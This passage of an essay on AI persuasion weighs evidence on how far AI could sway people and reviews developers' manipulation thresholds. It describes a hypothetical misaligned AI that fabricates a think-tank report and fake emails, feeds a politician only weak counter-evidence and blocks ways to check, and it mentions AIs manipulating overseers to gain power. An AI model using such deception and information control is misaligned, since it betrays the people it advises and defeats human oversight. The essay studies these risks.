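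It is hard to say how far this could go, because there is little good data on how much partners change each other's views. According to a figure Barnes cites, about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Most Americans had friends and relatives throughout those years, so ordinary relationships don't often reverse someone's politics. This is weak evidence about companions, though, because people tend to choose friends and partners who already agree with them. Some users developed delusions over weeks of talking with a chatbot, which shows that beliefs can change a lot, but the chatbot was encouraging ideas that began with the user.

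Barnes also expected attractive avatars and convincing fake videos to help. A fake video might sway people who know it could be fake, especially if the AI designed it for them. But she pointed out that people have long been able to fake photographs without doing much harm. An AI would also give information more slowly if it spoke aloud.

### Controlling what someone hears

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that turns a busy politician against a longtime adviser. The AI has given excellent advice for months. When the politician ignored one of its warnings, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. It fabricates a think tank report claiming that the adviser's suggestions have consistently been wrong. Emails from constituents,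 some of them fake, call for action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the adviser's side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

None of these messages has to be brilliant, because the politician thinks several sources agree when they all trace back to one AI. Trusting the AI is also reasonable, since it has usually been right, and politicians who check everything may fall behind rivals who don't.

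The essay gives two reasons to doubt that the truth would come out: tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, and an AI that filters a politician's reading could hide any correction. The tobacco example is a poor comparison, because the executives profited from the false belief, whereas a politician loses by dismissing a loyal adviser. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if it could see the evidence and wasn't working with the first AI.

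The scenario also requires the AI to block every way the politician could discover the lie. Suppose there are six independent ways, such as phoning the adviser or meeting one of the constituents. If each has a 10% chance of working, the AI succeeds 53% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, it succeeds only 12% of the time. So the danger depends heavily on how many people and documents the AI can't reach.

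The essay assumes an AI that outperforms humans at all remote work, is trying to deceive people and faces no safeguards. Even then, it predicts that the AI would succeed with claims that sound slightly crazy, but not with claims such as "1 + 1 = 3". The lie about the adviser works because it could easily be true and the politician has no quick way to check it.

### Persuasion by offering good deals

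An AI could also influence people without deceiving them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them why. An AI could look for actions that benefit the person as well as itself or whoever controls it.

There may be few such actions between any two people, but there are far more in a large network. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The leader had little formal power, and Johnson's two predecessors had both lost their seats. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. If a senator from a farming state sat on a foreign affairs committee while a colleague who cared about diplomacy sat on agriculture, Johnson could arrange a swap that pleased both and left both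 owing him a favor. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still made deals with him.

An AI could track what millions of people want and consider far more possible deals than Johnson could. Each deal would bring it money, information or goodwill that it could use to arrange more. Binder therefore thinks that honest persuasion alone could make a sufficiently intelligent AI substantially superhuman.

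This could be dangerous even if nobody is misled. Each person may gain from a deal and still wish that the AI were less powerful. But someone who refuses gives up all the benefits of their deal and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competition between AI systems would help, because each would have to offer better terms, and people could use their own AI to compare the offers. Binder is unsure that the competition would last, since the AI that found the best deals could use its gains to move further ahead.

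An AI can influence what people do by offering them good deals, because it can change what they get from an action. If you don't want to move to another city, an AI might find you a better job there, and moving may then be in your interest. But better terms can't make a false claim true. An AI could pay you to say that the Earth is flat, and you might say it, but you would know you were doing it for the money. Some people might convince themselves it was true, but the deal wouldn't guarantee that.

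An AI's influence over actions has limits too. It must offer something the person wants more than what they would give up. Most parents would not sell a child at any price, and many people would refuse to betray a friend. Johnson's office also let him deliver what he promised, while an AI would need another way to assure people that it would keep its promises.

### Why persuasion may be hard to improve

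Barnes argues that our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from avoiding manipulation, so we should not expect many easy ways to control people to remain undiscovered. AI had more room to overtake people in mathematics, because evolution never shaped them to be good at proving theorems. Research into mind control has also had little success. Barnes gives the example of MKUltra, a CIA programme that tested drugs and other methods, though she thinks it wasn't especially well run.

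However, evolution prepared people for human persuaders, who get tired, can hold only one private conversation at a time and risk their reputation if they lie. Our ancestors never faced a speaker that could produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes or hold a million private conversations at once. Our defences are also a compromise, because someone who trusted nobody would learn nothing from others. The evolutionary argument therefore suggests that a simple trick is unlikely to work on everyone, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI adviser could persuade people by being useful and earning their trust.

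Returns may also diminish. If persuasion kept growing by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, raising a 13-point effect to 50 points would take 23 tenfold increases, far beyond anything developers could build. But better training methods have produced faster gains than larger models have, and progress has not obviously stopped. Three of the four newer models that Costello and colleagues tested promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had.

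Attention is also scarce, and Simon expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli sees persuasion as a useful test of whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks that are hard to evaluate, and finds that success in experiments has not yet carried over to the real world. Linch adds that industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models at about the same rate as other office work, and much less than software engineering. If AI systems were already better than professionals at most sales work, we would expect salespeople to rely on them as heavily as programmers do.

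These observations are good evidence about current systems but weaker evidence about future ones. Political campaigns have to compete for strangers' attention, whereas people choose to spend hours with an AI assistant or companion. If these assistants and companions became much more common, the companies that run them would have less trouble getting people's attention than political campaigns do.

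### A small lead across millions of people

AI persuasion could matter a lot without being much better than human persuasion. Kokotajlo argues that it would be a big deal if AI helped an idea spread 10% more effectively, or made requests 30% more likely to succeed.

A small advantage in persuasiveness can have a large effect as people pass an idea on. Suppose 1,000 people hear an idea, and each person who hears it passes it on to 0.95 others on average. In the thirtieth round, only about 215 new people hear it, and the idea is dying out. If a better message raises that average by 10%, to 1.045, the thirtieth round reaches about 3,700 new people, and the idea is still spreading. In practice, an idea eventually runs out of new people to reach, and its opponents can improve their messages too.

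Kokotajlo expected some groups to have much better tools than others, which could leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. Barnes worried that people would shut out other views for fear of manipulation, making it harder for societies to correct their mistakes. She still considered this threat perhaps a tenth as large as the risk of AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own.

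People usually learn to resist new kinds of propaganda, but their defences may not keep up with AI. Kokotajlo points out that AI tools can learn constantly from a whole population, while past propagandists had to rely on slow and unreliable signals. However, opponents can use the same tools, and a strong push in one direction often provokes a backlash.

An AI with a small lead could change the course of a society this way while failing to persuade most of the people it talked to. The argument is therefore a reason for concern about AI persuasion, but it isn't evidence that an AI could convince any particular person.

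### From superhuman to irresistible

An AI system more persuasive than every human might still fail sometimes, because it may be impossible to convince people of some things, however skilled the persuader is. Similarly, chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, but none can win with only a king left on the board.

Even an AI with a 99% chance of convincing any person of any claim could not reliably convince everyone of everything. If it tried 100 different claims on each person, and each attempt was independent, only about 37% of people would accept all of them.

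To get from "more persuasive than any human" to "able to convince anyone of anything", we would have to add at least four assumptions:

- For every person and every claim, there is some series of messages that would convince them.
- The AI can find those messages before the person stops trusting it.
- The person keeps listening for long enough.
- Nobody else, including another AI, changes the person's mind back.

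Some evidence suggests that a human brain can hold almost any belief. Barnes mentions people with neurological conditions who are certain that they don't exist, or that impostors have replaced their family. But illness, injury or drugs cause these delusions, and she thinks it is much harder to produce a chosen belief than one that brain damage tends to cause. She suggests that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate, which might help explain cults. For ordinary claims that people can check for themselves, there is no evidence that words that would convince them always exist.

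Even if the right words existed, a persuader would still have to find them. Kokotajlo describes an "Imperius Curse" (named after a Harry Potter spell), an input that makes its target agree to a request or adopt an ideology. He thinks it might work on AI systems but presumably not on people. Someone who has stolen a copy of an AI can test millions of inputs on it, starting again after each failure. A persuader can't reset a person, and each clumsy attempt may make that person more suspicious. A detailed enough simulation of the person would get around this, but nobody has shown that an AI can predict an individual's reactions nearly that well.

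People can also stop listening by closing the app, or by deciding in advance to ignore arguments on subjects they can't judge. An AI could prevent this only if it controlled their surroundings or had already earned their trust, and its power to persuade would then come partly from the situation and not only from what it said.

The last assumption fails whenever the AI has an equal opponent. Two systems arguing opposite sides to the same person can't both succeed. So if rival systems were about equally persuasive, none could reliably convince anyone of anything while the others were free to reply.

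No experiment supports all four assumptions together, and the theoretical results that allow unlimited persuasion apply only to listeners who keep misjudging the evidence in the same way. The assumptions are much easier to meet for some people and some claims. An isolated person who has relied on one AI for years may accept what it says about a distant war or a complicated investment, because they have no other source and no way to check.

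### How developers define dangerous persuasion

AI developers consider persuasion dangerous at levels below the ability to convince anyone of anything. The critical level in OpenAI's 2023 framework came closest to that ability, describing a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. But the company stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September by announcing a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the changes are likely to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. This is a much higher threshold than Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting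 shutdown* (2025) suggested when it described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs, which many chatbots already do.

The framework doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial or how many people it must affect. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably as research develops. The framework also sets a lower warning level for chemical and biological weapons, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm, but it sets no such level for manipulation.

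Google DeepMind (2026) said that it bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro changed many people's choices in the finance task, but the money was imaginary and the researchers did not measure serious harm, so the results are not enough to show that the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind has continued to assess newer models for manipulation, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

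Other developers also track persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk.

Google DeepMind recommends moderately strong security to stop people from stealing a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. It argues that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so the benefits of stronger security would not justify slowing innovation. This is plausible for a propaganda campaign that journalists and rivals can expose over several months, but less convincing for a fraud that succeeds in an afternoon or a relationship with a chatbot that nobody else sees.

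The threshold also treats manipulation as something people would use a model to do. Linch worries more about an AI that manipulates people to gain power for itself. The framework covers AI systems that escape human control in a separate section, but the thresholds there measure how well a model can avoid oversight and speed up AI research, not how well it can persuade the people overseeing it.
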